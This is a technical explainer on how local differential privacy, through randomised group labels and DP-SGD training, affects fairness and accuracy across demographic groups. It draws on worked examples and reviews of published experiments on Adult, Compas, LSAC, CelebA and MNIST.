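A comparison between whole groups can give a different answer from the same comparison within every cell. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, after a 1951 paper by Simpson, although Karl Pearson and George Yule had described it around the turn of the 20th century (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Simpson's Paradox*). Makhlouf and Arcolezi discuss two forms of it.

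Noise left the 26-point gap in S4 unchanged because of Yule's association paradox, in which groups fare equally within every cell but differ overall. The model refuses everyone at x = 0 and approves everyone at x = 1, and 94% of the privileged group has x = 1, compared with 68% of the unprivileged group.

S4's recorded outcomes show an association reversal, in which one group fares better within each cell but worse overall. The unprivileged group has a higher rate of favourable outcomes at x = 0 (19% against 0%) and at x = 1 (100% against 85%), but a lower rate overall (74% against 80%). The differences within cells don't appear in the predictions because both groups have the same majority outcome in each cell.

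Noise can worsen the unprivileged group's position when a reversal also appears in the predictions. For example, a college might sort 100 applicants from East and 100 from West into three exam bands. In the past, it favoured West applicants in the middle band and admitted both groups at equal rates in the other two.

| Exam band | East applicants | West applicants | Prediction from true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
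| High | 70 | 20 | Admit both |
| Middle | 20 | 20 | Admit West only |
| Low | 10 | 60 | Refuse both |

The model admits 70% of East and 40% of West, a gap of 30 points. Noise may close the gap in the middle band either by admitting East there, which makes the overall rates 90% and 40%, or by refusing West there, which makes them 70% and 20%. Both changes widen the overall gap to 50 points.

Makhlouf and Arcolezi note that randomising the label does not remove this form of the paradox. Their theorem implies that noise moves the disparity in favour of the group that is worse off within cells. Here that group is already ahead overall, so the gap must stay the same or grow. This contradicts their general conclusion that the unprivileged group benefits, since they define that group by its overall rate of favourable predictions.

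### Equal opportunity when the records are unreliable

The equal opportunity difference can reverse too. Among people with favourable outcomes in both S3 and S5, the original model approves 87% of the privileged group and 15% of the unprivileged group. With enough noise, the rates become 87% and 100%, so a 72-point gap against the unprivileged group becomes a 13-point gap against the privileged group. The 13-point gap arises because the model always refuses the three privileged people at x = 0 who have favourable outcomes, and the unprivileged group has no such people. Makhlouf and Arcolezi say the reversal doesn't contradict their theorem on equal opportunity, because the theorem requires recorded outcomes to be reliable and neither dataset meets that condition.

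Noise can even create a gap where there was none. In the version of S2 where the unprivileged group makes up 66% of people, the original model approves everyone with a favourable outcome. With enough noise, the model rejects 42% of such people in the privileged group but still approves all of them in the unprivileged group. In one of Makhlouf and colleagues' experiments on the Adult income data, noise similarly widened a small gap in the rate of wrongful approvals.

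If the recorded outcomes are biased, the measure may also count the wrong people as deserving. At x = 1 in S5, 85% of the privileged group has favourable outcomes but only 39% of the unprivileged group does. If these are a lender's past decisions, and 85% of each group at x = 1 would have repaid, then about 37 of the 44 unprivileged people there deserve approval, instead of the 17 on record. The original model would then approve only 7% of deserving people in the unprivileged group, rather than the 15% calculated from the records.

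Measured against the records, noise lowers the model's accuracy from 77% to 67%, because the noisy model approves 27 more people with unfavourable recorded outcomes and only 17 more with favourable ones. Measured against who would really have repaid, accuracy rises from 57% to 87%. The training data would be identical if the records showed actual repayments and the 27 approvals were real mistakes, so the lender would need other evidence to tell the two cases apart, such as repayment records from a lender that had approved similar people.

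## How well does randomising group labels work on real data?

On real records, randomising group labels usually narrows the gap in favourable decisions a little, with almost no loss of accuracy, but rarely closes it. Researchers have achieved larger reductions by also randomising attributes such as age, but this leaves the classifier with less information.

### Randomising one label

Makhlouf and Arcolezi also tested their theorems with random forests trained on four real datasets. The table leaves out German credit, which showed no stable trend.

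| Dataset | Unprivileged group | Favourable outcomes in the data | Change in statistical disparity | Source of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compas | Black defendants | 24% | 0.21 → 0.15 | Other defendants' rate fell |
| LSAC | Black candidates | 94% | 0.13 → 0.09 | Black candidates' rate rose |
| Adult | Women | 82% | Fell by about 0.02 | Women's rate rose |

About 70% of the gap remained in Compas and LSAC. If the Compas result held for all 5,915 defendants, about 140 non-black defendants would lose a low-risk prediction and no black defendants would gain one.

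On Adult, the improvement was concentrated among people with little education, where the gap between men and women fell from 0.39 to 0.22. Only about one woman in eight is in that category, so a 17-point rise for them would lift the rate for all women by about 2 points, which is the entire reported gain.

These results change in the direction the theorems predict, but they don't test the predicted thresholds, because Makhlouf and Arcolezi publish outcome counts for only one feature per dataset. In the Compas counts, unfavourable outcomes are more common in both groups at both levels of that feature. In Adult and LSAC, favourable outcomes are at least as common as unfavourable ones for every combination of group and feature level. A majority-rule model that used only these features would give everyone in a dataset the same prediction, with or without noise, so the measured changes must come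 from features outside the published counts.

In one exception to the theorems, a conditional gap rose very slightly in the experiments at ε = 1. Makhlouf and Arcolezi attribute the rise to the learning algorithm's inaccuracy.

### Randomising several attributes

Proxies can preserve a gap after the group label has become useless, so some researchers randomise likely proxies as well. Arcolezi and colleagues randomised four attributes in each of three datasets and trained gradient-boosted decision trees on the randomised data. They randomised gender, race, native country and age in Adult, and race, gender, family income and full-time status in LSAC. The third dataset, ACSCoverage, contains 98,739 people in Texas. For this dataset, the models predicted who has public health insurance, and the researchers compared people with and without a disability.

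Each randomised answer reveals a little about the person, and the ε values add up. The usual solution is to divide the total budget equally among the attributes, but Arcolezi and colleagues divided it in proportion to each attribute's number of possible values. Of the four attributes they used from the Adult dataset, gender has 2 values, country 41, age 74 and race 5, so gender receives only 2/122 of the budget. At a total ε of 10, 54% of gender labels stay true, compared with 92% under an equal split.

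Arcolezi and colleagues report that their method made the Adult model slightly fairer at every privacy level they tried, up to ε = 50. But even at ε = 50, the method gives gender a budget of only 0.82 and flips about 31% of gender labels. It reduces the gap at weak privacy levels largely because it adds far more noise to gender, the label that matters for fairness.

On Adult, statistical disparity fell from 0.37 to about 0.34, and women's rate of favourable predictions rose from 44% of men's to about 48%. These figures imply that women's rate rose from roughly 29% to 31%, while men's stayed near 65%. The model lost about 1% on each measure of performance.

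The study compared seven local methods. The best balance of privacy, fairness and accuracy came from generalised randomised response, which extends randomised response to several categories, and subset selection, which reports a set of values that is likely to include the true one. Some of the other methods can produce contradictory records, such as one that lists a person as both a man and a woman. Binary local hashing, which reduces each answer to a single noisy bit, gave the least accurate models.

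Makhlouf and colleagues compared randomising one attribute with randomising several. On Compas, randomising race alone reduced statistical disparity from 0.23 to 0.15, while randomising race, sex and age together reduced it to 0. On artificial data, the gap disappeared at ε = 2 when several attributes were randomised, but only at ε = 0.1 when one was. They recommend randomising as many sensitive attributes as possible.

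That recommendation does not account for the fact that the gap may have disappeared because the models gave nearly everyone the same prediction. In the Compas experiment, the number of prior offences was the only feature left untouched. Makhlouf and Arcolezi report that 48% of black defendants had many prior offences, compared with about 33% of other defendants. A model that still relied on this feature would probably show some gap, but the disparity was zero. In the artificial data, the randomised attributes were the model's only features, so with enough noise it could not tell people apart.

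Several attributes can be randomised in two ways. The independent method randomises each one separately. The combined method treats a whole combination, such as "woman, aged 40, born in Mexico", as a single category. Makhlouf and colleagues found that the independent method worked better on Compas at ε = 4, where the absolute equal opportunity difference was 0.09, against 0.27 for the combined method. On Adult at ε = 8, the combined method did slightly better, with 0.38 against 0.43. They attribute this to the Adult attributes being more closely related to one another. With strong noise, the two methods gave similar results.

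Neither method preserved much information about gender in the Adult test. The four attributes that Arcolezi and colleagues used have 30,340 possible combinations. At ε = 8, the combined method would report the true combination for fewer than 9% of people and the true gender for about 54%. The independent method with a proportional split would leave about 53% of gender labels true. Makhlouf and colleagues also randomised marital status, which adds more noise to the labels. The remaining gap of around 0.4 must therefore come mostly from other information, such as education and working hours.

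### Which group's predictions change

Makhlouf and colleagues varied the share of favourable outcomes in Adult by moving the income threshold. At $10,000 and about $26,000, the gap between women and men narrowed mainly because women's rate of favourable predictions rose. At $50,000, where only about a quarter of people have a favourable outcome, it narrowed mainly because men's rate fell. They found the same pattern in Compas and in artificial data.

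The mixing lemma explains this. For example, a cell might contain 40 men and 20 women with the same education and working hours. The table shows how many of them earn more than each threshold, and gives Δ as a number of people instead of a share.

| Threshold | Men above it | Women above it | Δ men | Δ women | Effect of noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 36 of 40 | 8 of 20 | +32 | −4 | Women gain below ε = 2.08 |
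| High | 22 of 40 | 2 of 20 | +4 | −16 | Men lose below ε = 1.39 |

Both rows cover the same people and differ only in the definition of success. When most people succeed, the majority in a disputed cell tends to be favourable, so noise raises the unprivileged group's rate. Noise tends to lower the privileged group's rate when success is rare.

This limits what we can conclude from the 2024 Adult result. In that test, 82% of people had a "high" income, which implies a low threshold. Most researchers use $50,000, and the 2023 experiments suggest that at that level men would lose favourable predictions rather than women gaining them.

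### Gaps that can widen

A change that equalises favourable predictions can make accuracy less equal. With the low threshold in the table, the original model correctly classifies 36 of the 40 men and 12 of the 20 women. Once noise flips the women's prediction, it correctly classifies only 8 women. The gap in favourable predictions falls from 100 percentage points to zero, but the accuracy gap grows from 30 points to 50.

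Makhlouf and colleagues found wider gaps in accuracy and in precision, the share of favourable predictions that are correct, on both Compas and their artificial data. On Adult, these gaps stayed about the same in the main comparison. When they varied the threshold, accuracy fell more for the unprivileged group if favourable outcomes were common or evenly balanced with unfavourable ones, and more for the privileged group if favourable outcomes were rare. In the example above, too, the group whose predictions change loses accuracy.

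Arcolezi and colleagues found that the original model on ACSCoverage was 17 percentage points more accurate for the unprivileged group, and that noise increased this difference to 30 points. This 13-point change is much bigger than the 3-point improvement in statistical disparity on Adult, even though the paper's title says that local differential privacy has "NO disparate impact on fairness".

Noise can also make an already fair model less fair. It widened the small gap in wrongful approvals on Adult, and a small accuracy gap when Makhlouf and colleagues set the income threshold at about $26,000. An organisation would need to measure its model's existing gaps before expecting noise to help.

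### Designing noise to reduce unfairness

For data with two groups, Ghoukasian and Asoodeh designed label noise that minimises the gap in recorded outcomes, or data gap. It assigns the larger group's labels at random and leaves most of the smaller group's labels unchanged.

Suppose a lender has records for 800 borrowers from a larger group, 60% of whom repaid, and 200 from a smaller group, 30% of whom repaid. At ε = 1, the method labels 400 people from the larger group correctly and 400 incorrectly, and about 163 people from the smaller group correctly and 37 incorrectly. The repayment rate is then 57.5% among people labelled as the larger group and 51.3% among those labelled as the smaller group.

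The method meets the privacy limit exactly. Someone in the larger group is reported as a member of the larger group 50% of the time, while someone in the smaller group is reported as a member of the larger group 18.4% of the time. The ratio of these rates is 2.72, or e^1.

| Method | ε | Gap in recorded outcomes | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | – | 30 points | 100% |
| Ordinary randomised response | 1 | 9.6 points | 73% |
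| Ghoukasian and Asoodeh's method | 1 | 6.2 points | 56% |
| Ordinary randomised response | 0.64 | 6.2 points | 65% |

The last row shows a weakness in the claim that the method is optimal. Ordinary randomised response can achieve the same data gap with stronger privacy and more true labels if the lender chooses a smaller ε. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh exclude this option by comparing only methods whose privacy level is exactly ε.

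With more than two groups, Ghoukasian and Asoodeh measure the largest proportional difference between any group's rate and the overall rate. In the lending example, the overall repayment rate is 54% and the smaller group's is 30%, so the measure is 1 − 30/54, or 0.44. They then search by computer for the probability of reporting each group, given a person's true group. These probabilities must satisfy the privacy limit, keep true answers at least as likely as false ones, and keep the total share of false labels below a chosen level.

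There is no general formula for the answer, and the calculation gets harder as the number of groups grows. It also requires each group's size and rate of favourable outcomes, which an organisation that hasn't yet collected group labels may have to estimate from another source. The two-group method requires knowing only which group is smaller.

Ghoukasian and Asoodeh tested the designs with gradient-boosted trees on Adult and LSAC. With gender as the group label, the designs were about as accurate as ordinary randomised response and a model trained on true labels. Their fairness advantage grew with ε. On LSAC, both statistical disparity and the equal opportunity difference fell by nearly half, while the improvement on Adult was at least 2 percentage points. In tests with five racial groups, five income groups and ten combinations of race and gender, the designed noise also performed about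 as well as standard methods at small ε and better at large ε.

In the two-group case, the advantage at large ε has little to do with privacy. The method still randomises the larger group's labels, although the weak privacy guarantee doesn't require it.

### From fairer data to fairer predictions

Ghoukasian and Asoodeh's theorem connecting the data gap to the gap in a classifier's predictions rests on a trade-off that Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders had proved earlier. For the classifiers that the theorem covers, which can't become fairer without losing accuracy,

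share of errors = 2 × (first group's share of the data) × (second group's share) × (data gap − classifier gap).

In the lending example, a perfect classifier would reproduce the 30-point gap in the data. Suppose a fairer classifier refuses 24 people in the larger group who repaid and approves 24 in the smaller group who did not. The approval rate falls by 3 points in the larger group and rises by 12 points in the smaller one, so the gap shrinks to 15 points. The classifier makes 48 errors per 1,000 people, which matches the formula's result of 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.048.

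If accuracy and group shares stay fixed, the formula implies that any reduction in the data gap reduces the classifier gap by the same amount. But the designed noise, like ordinary randomised response, changes the reported shares. In this example, they go from 80% and 20% to about 44% and 56%. The theorem also measures the gap between groups as labelled in the training data, whereas the experiments measure it between the true groups. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem.

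### Comparison with ordinary fairness methods

Ghoukasian and Asoodeh also compared their noise at ε = 1 with two methods that use true group labels. FairProjection adjusts a trained model's predictions to meet a chosen fairness target, and FairBalance gives different weights to training examples. In each table cell, the first figure is for the ordinary method and the second for the designed noise. Mean equalized odds is the average of the gaps in rightful and wrongful approvals.

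| Dataset | Ordinary method | Accuracy (%) | Main gap (points) | Mean equalized odds (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | FairProjection | 86.1 / 86.1 | Statistical disparity: 11.5 / 11.0 | 6.7 / 5.8 |
| Compas | FairProjection | 68.1 / 68.1 | Statistical disparity: 26.8 / 24.3 | 22.3 / 20.2 |
| Bank marketing | FairBalance | 84.5 / 90.1 | Equal opportunity: 8.6 / 3.7 | 2.3 / 2.7 |
| Student maths grades | FairBalance | 91.7 / 91.6 | Equal opportunity: 5.8 / 5.1 | 5.2 / 5.1 |
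| German credit | FairBalance | 70.4 / 76.3 | Equal opportunity: 19.7 / 19.7 | 17.2 / 20.6 |

The designed noise did slightly better than FairProjection at the same accuracy. However, FairProjection lets a developer accept lower accuracy in exchange for a smaller gap, and this comparison covers only one setting of that trade-off. On Compas, both methods left a gap of about 25 points.

Compared with FairBalance, the noise produced more accurate models on two of the three datasets, but its mean equalized odds gap was slightly larger on the same two. The biggest apparent improvement, on the bank data, is unreliable because FairBalance's figures of 2.3 for mean equalized odds and 8.6 for equal opportunity difference can't both be correct. By definition, the first can't be less than half the second.

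### Would deleting the label work as well?

Deleting the group labels would probably narrow the gap in favourable decisions about as well as ordinary randomised response, as the theory predicts. The experiments compare models trained on noisy labels with models trained on true ones, so they don't show that noise has any advantage over deletion.

The case for noisy labels is that an organisation can still use them to check and correct its model. Mozannar and colleagues prove that a classifier that ignores the reported label has exactly zero gap between reported groups only when it has zero gap between true groups. This holds for several measures, including statistical disparity and equalized odds. If the classifier uses the reported label, it can appear fair between reported groups and still be unfair between true ones.

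Real gaps are rarely zero, and correcting the measurements for the noise magnifies random error. Suppose 30% of a lender's applicants belong to the unprivileged group, the lender approves about half of all applicants, and the true approval gap is 20 points. The margins below are approximate 95% margins of error after correction.

| Labels | Gap before correction | Margin with 1,000 applicants | Margin with 100,000 applicants |
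|---|---|---|---|
| True | 20 points | ±7 points | ±0.7 points |
| ε = 1 | 8 points | ±16 points | ±1.6 points |
| ε = 0.24 | 2 points | ±62 points | ±6 points |
| ε = 0.1 | 0.8 points | More than ±100 points | ±15 points |

A large lender could audit its model quite precisely at ε = 1, but a small one could barely detect a 20-point gap. Noise might also help by changing the model's predictions, but that may take too much noise for a useful audit. In the artificial dataset S2, predictions changed only once ε fell to about 0.24, and at that level a lender would need a very large number of applicants to measure the gap.

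Small groups are the hardest to audit. Mozannar and colleagues' bound on the error in measuring equalized odds depends on the smallest combination of group and outcome, such as minority applicants who defaulted. If that combination's share of the data halves, the bound requires 16 times as many people for the same precision. Actual errors may be well below the bound.

Mozannar and colleagues also used noisy labels to train fairer models, in two steps:

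1. They use half of the data to train a classifier that ignores group labels when making predictions, while limiting the gap between reported groups.
2. They use the other half to estimate the classifier's error rates for the true groups, then change some predictions at random to equalise those rates. The chance of a change depends on the original prediction and the person's reported group.

The test on Adult used logistic regression and gender labels. The two-step model had smaller equalized odds gaps than the first step alone at every privacy level. It was also less accurate, although the difference shrank as ε increased. At small ε, the first step had almost no effect on fairness, because noise hid the gaps that step was supposed to limit.

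Ghoukasian and Asoodeh repeated the procedure with their own noise. On LSAC, their version gave smaller gaps at most privacy levels, with similar accuracy. On Adult at small ε, it gave higher accuracy but larger gaps.

The second step requires the lender to collect a noisy group label from every new applicant and use it in the decision. Where the law forbids this, the lender can use only the first step. Mozannar and colleagues set the legal question aside.

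They also consider letting people choose whether to disclose their true group. For equalized odds, an audit of those who disclose is accurate if the choice depends only on group and outcome and the classifier uses only other features. But if richer members of a group are more willing to disclose, for example, the audit could miss discrimination against poorer members. *Group Fairness with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* (Shah, Shen and colleagues, 2024) studies the wider problem of training fair models when group labels are missing or noisy.

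A trusted organisation that holds the true group labels can add noise during training instead. Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues (2018), in *Differentially Private Fair Learning*, designed two such algorithms that satisfy both differential privacy and equalized odds. They found that requiring privacy, fairness and accuracy together creates new trade-offs, which can be milder if the model is allowed to use group membership in its decisions.

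Mozannar and colleagues compared the guarantees for one of these algorithms with those for the first step of their own. In the central version, stronger privacy weakens the guarantees for both accuracy and fairness. In the local version, it weakens the fairness guarantee much more but leaves the accuracy guarantee unchanged.

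## Why does private training often cost small groups more accuracy?

DP-SGD limits how much any one example can change a model during training, then adds noise to hide the influence that remains. A model usually needs large corrections from a few examples to learn about a small group. DP-SGD shrinks those corrections, and the noise can then obscure them.

### How DP-SGD works

A neural network makes predictions using adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a program measures the network's errors with a quantity called the loss. For each example, it calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that describe how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. The overall size of a gradient is its norm, and badly wrong predictions tend to produce large norms.

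Ordinary stochastic gradient descent averages the gradients from a random batch of examples, then moves the parameters a short way in the direction that reduces the loss. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, added steps that make this private:

1. Choose a random batch of examples.
2. Calculate a separate gradient, g, for each example.
3. Clip each gradient by multiplying it by min(1, S/‖g‖), where ‖g‖ is its norm. A gradient larger than the bound S shrinks to S, and a smaller one stays the same.
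4. Add the clipped gradients together.
5. Add Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve) to every entry of the sum. The standard deviation is σ = z × S, where z is the noise multiplier.
6. Divide by the batch size and update the parameters.
7. Add the privacy cost of this step to a running total.

Private training adds noise at each step, although it would be simpler to train normally and add noise to the finished parameters. Abadi and colleagues point out that nobody has a good way to calculate how much one example affects the finished parameters, and noise large enough for the worst case would ruin the model. An example's effect on a single step is easy to calculate if gradients have a maximum size, which clipping sets. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide, notes that clipping has to happen before averaging, because clipping only the average would not limit what one person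 contributes.

Every step uses the data again, so the privacy loss accumulates. Abadi and colleagues also devised a tighter way to add it up. In their example, training takes 10,000 steps, each using 1% of the data, with z = 4 and δ = 0.00001. The best earlier method gives an ε of 9.34, and theirs gives 1.26. The model and the noise are the same in both cases, which is another reason to be careful when comparing ε between papers.

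DP-SGD is still in use. The model card for Google's *vaultgemma 1b*, a language model with a billion parameters, lists it as the training method.

### A batch worked by hand

In a simplified example, a batch has 98 examples from a larger group and 2 from a smaller one. The model has two parameters. The first affects predictions only for the larger group, and the second only for the smaller group. The model already does fairly well on the larger group, so each example from that group has a gradient of 2, while each example from the smaller group has a gradient of 12. The clipping bound S is 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.8.

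| | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of gradients before clipping | 196 | 24 |
| Sum after clipping | 98 | 2 |
| Share of the sum that remains | 50% | 8% |
| Noise compared with the clipped sum | 0.8% | 40% |

Before clipping, the smaller group supplies 2% of the examples but 11% of the total correction. Ordinary training makes up for a group's small size because the group's gradients stay large, and keep adjusting the parameters, until the model's predictions for that group improve. Clipping reduces the group's share of the correction to 2%.

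A higher learning rate, meaning a longer move at each step, would not restore the balance between the groups. Doubling it would bring the larger group's correction back to 196, but the smaller group's would be only 4 instead of 24. Raising S to 12 would restore the balance, because every gradient would be left intact. But the noise is proportional to S, so it would rise to 9.6, which is still 40% of the smaller group's sum.

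The noise matters more in real networks because DP-SGD adds it to every parameter separately, while the clipping bound applies to the whole gradient. Suppose the clipping bound S is again 1 and each clipped gradient is spread evenly over 100 parameters. The smaller group's two examples then add only 0.2 to each of their parameters, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.8, so each parameter has about a 40% chance of moving the wrong way. The larger group adds 9.8 to each of its parameters, which almost always exceeds the noise. Errors from noise partly cancel over many steps, but more steps also weaken the privacy guarantee.

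*Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* contains a general formula for these two effects. For each group in a batch, the expected error in its average gradient is at most

(average amount that clipping removes) + (typical size of the noise) / (number of examples from the group).

In the first version of the example, with typical noise of 0.8, the limit is about 1.01 for the larger group and 11.4 for the smaller one. Only the second term contains the number of examples, so a large group can also lose more accuracy if its gradients are large for some other reason, as researchers later found in census data.

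Some of this tension comes from differential privacy itself. In the reviews published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2019), one anonymous reviewer of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's paper called its result a natural consequence of the definition, because if no single record can have much influence, a class with fewer records will have less influence in total. The reviewer added that the outcome was not inevitable, since researchers might find techniques that counteract it.

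### The 2019 experiments

Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov were the first to show convincingly that training neural networks privately can reduce accuracy more for small groups. They generally aimed for an ε below 10.

The face experiment used a gender classifier trained on 29,500 images of lighter-skinned people and 500 of darker-skinned people. Private training reduced accuracy more for the darker-skinned faces. The test set had the same proportions, so only about 83 of its 5,000 images showed darker-skinned people. An accuracy of 80% on so few images would have a margin of error of roughly 9 percentage points. The darker-skinned faces also came from a different image collection, so differences between the photographs may have contributed. Another NeurIPS reviewer objected that a ratio of about 60 to 1 matches neither the American population nor the world's.

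In the second experiment, models classified 60,000 tweets in Standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English as positive or negative. At ε = 3.87 and ε = 8.99, the private models learned the Standard American English tweets almost perfectly, but their accuracy on the African-American English tweets fell much further than the ordinary model's.

After two days of training on this task, the private model still couldn't match the ordinary one, so Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov made the task easier by adding an emoji to 90% of the tweets, with a different emoji for each combination of dialect and sentiment. A model could therefore classify most tweets by learning four emojis, two of which appeared in about 27,000 tweets each and the other two in about 450 each. The result is good evidence that DP-SGD makes rare signals hard to learn, but weaker evidence about how private models handle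 dialect.

In a third test, a model sorted 60,000 nature photographs into eight classes. The largest class, birds, had 20,574 images and the smallest, ray-finned fishes, had 1,119. At ε = 4.67, the private model was nearly as accurate as the ordinary one on the large classes but much less accurate on the smaller ones, except reptiles.

### Clipping and noise on handwritten digits

To find the cause, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which models train quickly. They cut the number of 8s from 5,851 to 500 and left about 6,000 of each other digit. They then compared the model's accuracy on 8s and 2s, which it rarely confuses with the same digits. A random batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s.

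The private model used S = 1 and z = 0.8, and trained for 60 epochs, or passes through the data. This gave an ε of 6.23, which is slightly too low because the calculation assumed 60,000 images instead of the 54,649 that remained. The experiment also included models trained with clipping alone and with noise alone, to separate the effects of the two.

| Training | Accuracy on 8 | Average gradient norm for 8 |
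|---|---|---|
| No clipping or noise | 97% | 12 at first, below 1 after 10 epochs |
| Clipping only | 93% | 116 at first, below 20 after 50 epochs |
| Noise only | 93% | High at first, then a quick drop |
| Clipping and noise | 77% | 170 at its peak, 110 after 60 epochs |

Compared with ordinary training, private training lowered accuracy on the digit 2 from 99% to 98% and accuracy on the digit 8 by 20 percentage points.

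Clipping alone and noise alone each lowered accuracy on the digit 8 by 4 percentage points, so if their effects added up, accuracy would have been 89%. Together they lowered it much further. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest that large gradients can overcome the noise if nothing clips them, and that without noise, clipped gradients can still slowly improve the parts of the model that other digits don't affect. When both are used, clipping shrinks a gradient of 110 to 1 before noise is added. Large gradients therefore withstand noise better than small ones, as a reviewer expected, but only without clipping. Neither clipping nor noise alone can replace DP-SGD, because clipping adds no randomness and noise can't guarantee privacy when gradients have no maximum size.

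The gradient norms also show that the private model never finished learning the 8s. During private training, the average norm fell from 23 to 11 for the other digits, but at the end it was still ten times as high for the 8s. Training for more epochs used up more of the privacy budget without closing the gap. Larger batches narrowed the gap, but they raised ε and overall accuracy still fell. With only 50 images of 8, the model could not learn the digit at any ε below 10.

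*Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment* separates two effects of clipping on a batch's total gradient. Clipping makes the gradient smaller and turns it away from the direction that would help the small group. The paper compares two digit models trained without noise, one with only the change in size and the other with only the change in direction. Accuracy on 8, the small group, was 93.5% with the change in size and 84.1% with the change in direction, while accuracy on 2 was 99.0% and 96.8%. A gradient of the wrong size still leads towards a better model and can be corrected with a different learning rate, whereas one that keeps pointing the wrong way adds to the error at every step.

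Two groups of researchers repeated the main digit experiment and found even bigger losses on 8.

| Experiment | ε | Accuracy on 2 | Accuracy on 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov | 6.23 | 99% → 98% | 97% → 77% |
| *Removing Disparate Impact* | 6.55 | 99% → 92% | 93% → 25% |
| *Gradient Misalignment* | 5.90 | 98% → 89% | 84% → 26% |

Accuracy falls more on the digit 8 in all three results. But the loss ranges from 20 to 68 percentage points at similar values of ε, so its size must depend heavily on details of the model and training.

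There is also some mathematical support. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, derived an upper limit on each group's loss for a simple image classifier. The part of the limit that comes from privacy noise is proportional to

1 / (group's share of the data × clipping factor × feature-to-noise ratio).

The clipping factor is smaller when clipping removes more of a group's gradients. The feature-to-noise ratio is the strength of the patterns that identify the group's examples relative to the strength of the privacy noise. If a group's share of the data halves and nothing else changes, this part of the upper limit on its loss doubles. The actual loss may be well below that limit, but Xu and Chen also prove a lower limit whose noise term grows as the group's share shrinks. In their test on artificial data, the gaps between four groups widened as noise increased.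 The smallest group also had the weakest features, so the test doesn't separate the effect of size from the effect of weak features.

### "The poor become poorer"

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that private training usually reduces accuracy most in classes where the ordinary model was already weak, an effect they call "the poor become poorer". They trained a model to guess age from 60,000 face photographs and tested it on 72 combinations of age, gender and skin colour. As in the worked batch, a class that the model predicts badly has large gradients, so clipping removes the most from them. One reviewer thought the graphs for this test showed very little without a trend line or a statistical analysis.

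Private training did not reduce accuracy for every group. Reptiles were one exception, and people with very small vocabularies were another. In an experiment with 80,000 Reddit users, a model learned to predict the next word of a post. Compared with the ordinary model, the private one was less accurate for people who used between 500 and 1,000 different words, about equally accurate for those with large vocabularies, and much more accurate for those with very small ones. Private training had pushed the model towards the most common words, which suited people who used few others. Accuracy losses grew with vocabulary size only up to a point, although the paper's introduction states the pattern without that limit. The privacy guarantee was also weaker in this experiment, with an ε above the usual target of 10.

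Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov conclude that private training reduces accuracy for "complex" groups as well as small ones. A reviewer complained that they never define "complex", and that a fair test of group size would first have to show that private training affects the classes equally when they are the same size. The digit experiment has this weakness. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov chose 8 because the ordinary model missed it most often, so part of the loss may come from its difficulty.

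### Accuracy and favourable decisions

These experiments all measured accuracy, not how often each group received favourable decisions. If private training causes a lender's model to make 15 more mistakes per 100 applicants from a small group, the group's approval rate could rise or fall by 15 percentage points, depending on whether the new mistakes are approvals or refusals. A wider accuracy gap doesn't always come with a wider gap in other measures of performance, either. Demelius and colleagues found that, on the Adult data, DP-SGD widened the accuracy gap between men and women but not the gap in how well the model ranked people by their likely income.

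Randomising group labels also adds noise in a different place from DP-SGD. It mainly makes it harder for a model to treat the groups differently, and it doesn't clip anyone's influence on training. DP-SGD disturbs everything the model learns, and can harm a small group even when the model never receives a group label, as with the faces.

Label noise can close the gap in favourable predictions between groups while opening a gap in accuracy in the same model. In Makhlouf and Arcolezi's dataset S2, enough noise eliminates a 65-point gap in favourable predictions. But it also lowers accuracy for the smaller, unprivileged group from 100% to 35%, while the privileged group's accuracy stays at 100%.

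## Does group size decide who is harmed, or do other properties of the data?

Group size partly determines who loses accuracy under private training. Researchers have found cases where larger groups lose more than smaller ones, and where groups of equal size lose very different amounts. They have proposed other causes, including the size of a group's gradients, how easily noise changes its predictions, and how clipping changes the direction of the model's updates. Several of these explanations come with a remedy. Trying the remedy also tests the explanation, because a remedy aimed at the wrong cause should fail.

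### When the imbalance is mild

In *Neither Private Nor Fair*, Farrand, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2020) studied milder imbalances and looser privacy budgets than Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had. They trained models to detect smiles in 30,000 CelebA photographs and varied men's share of the photographs from 30% down to 0.1%.

When men made up 30% of the data, private training widened the accuracy gap between women and men by about 5 percentage points, both at ε = 4.98 and at the very loose ε = 16.2. When they made up 0.1% (30 men), the gap reached 52 points at ε = 4.98 and 19 points at ε = 16.2. With a 52-point gap, the model was right about men at most 48% of the time, which is no better than chance.

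Farrand and colleagues conclude that even a slight imbalance can cause unequal harm. But the gap between women and men barely changed as men's share of the training data fell from 30% to 1%, when it would be expected to grow if group size were the cause. They also never trained a model on equal numbers of women and men, or on a majority of men. If men's smiles are harder for a private model to detect, a similar gap could appear with no imbalance.

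The collapse at 0.1% does look like an effect of group size. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that a group's signal grows with the square root of its size, while the privacy noise stays constant. By this rule, cutting a group from 30% of the data to 1% weakens its signal by a factor of about 5, and cutting it to 0.1% weakens it by a factor of about 17. Accuracy may stay steady at first and then drop suddenly because, as Xu and Chen point out, noise raises a model's loss gradually, but a prediction changes only when a score crosses a threshold.

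Stronger privacy did not always widen the gap. Except at the most extreme imbalance, the gap was closer to that of the model trained without privacy at ε = 1.15 than at looser privacy budgets. Farrand and colleagues suggest that so much noise makes the model almost random. That seems too strong, since the model trained on data that was 10% men was still right 71% of the time, compared with 92% without privacy. The gap narrowed because women's accuracy fell further than men's.

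### Larger groups with larger gradients

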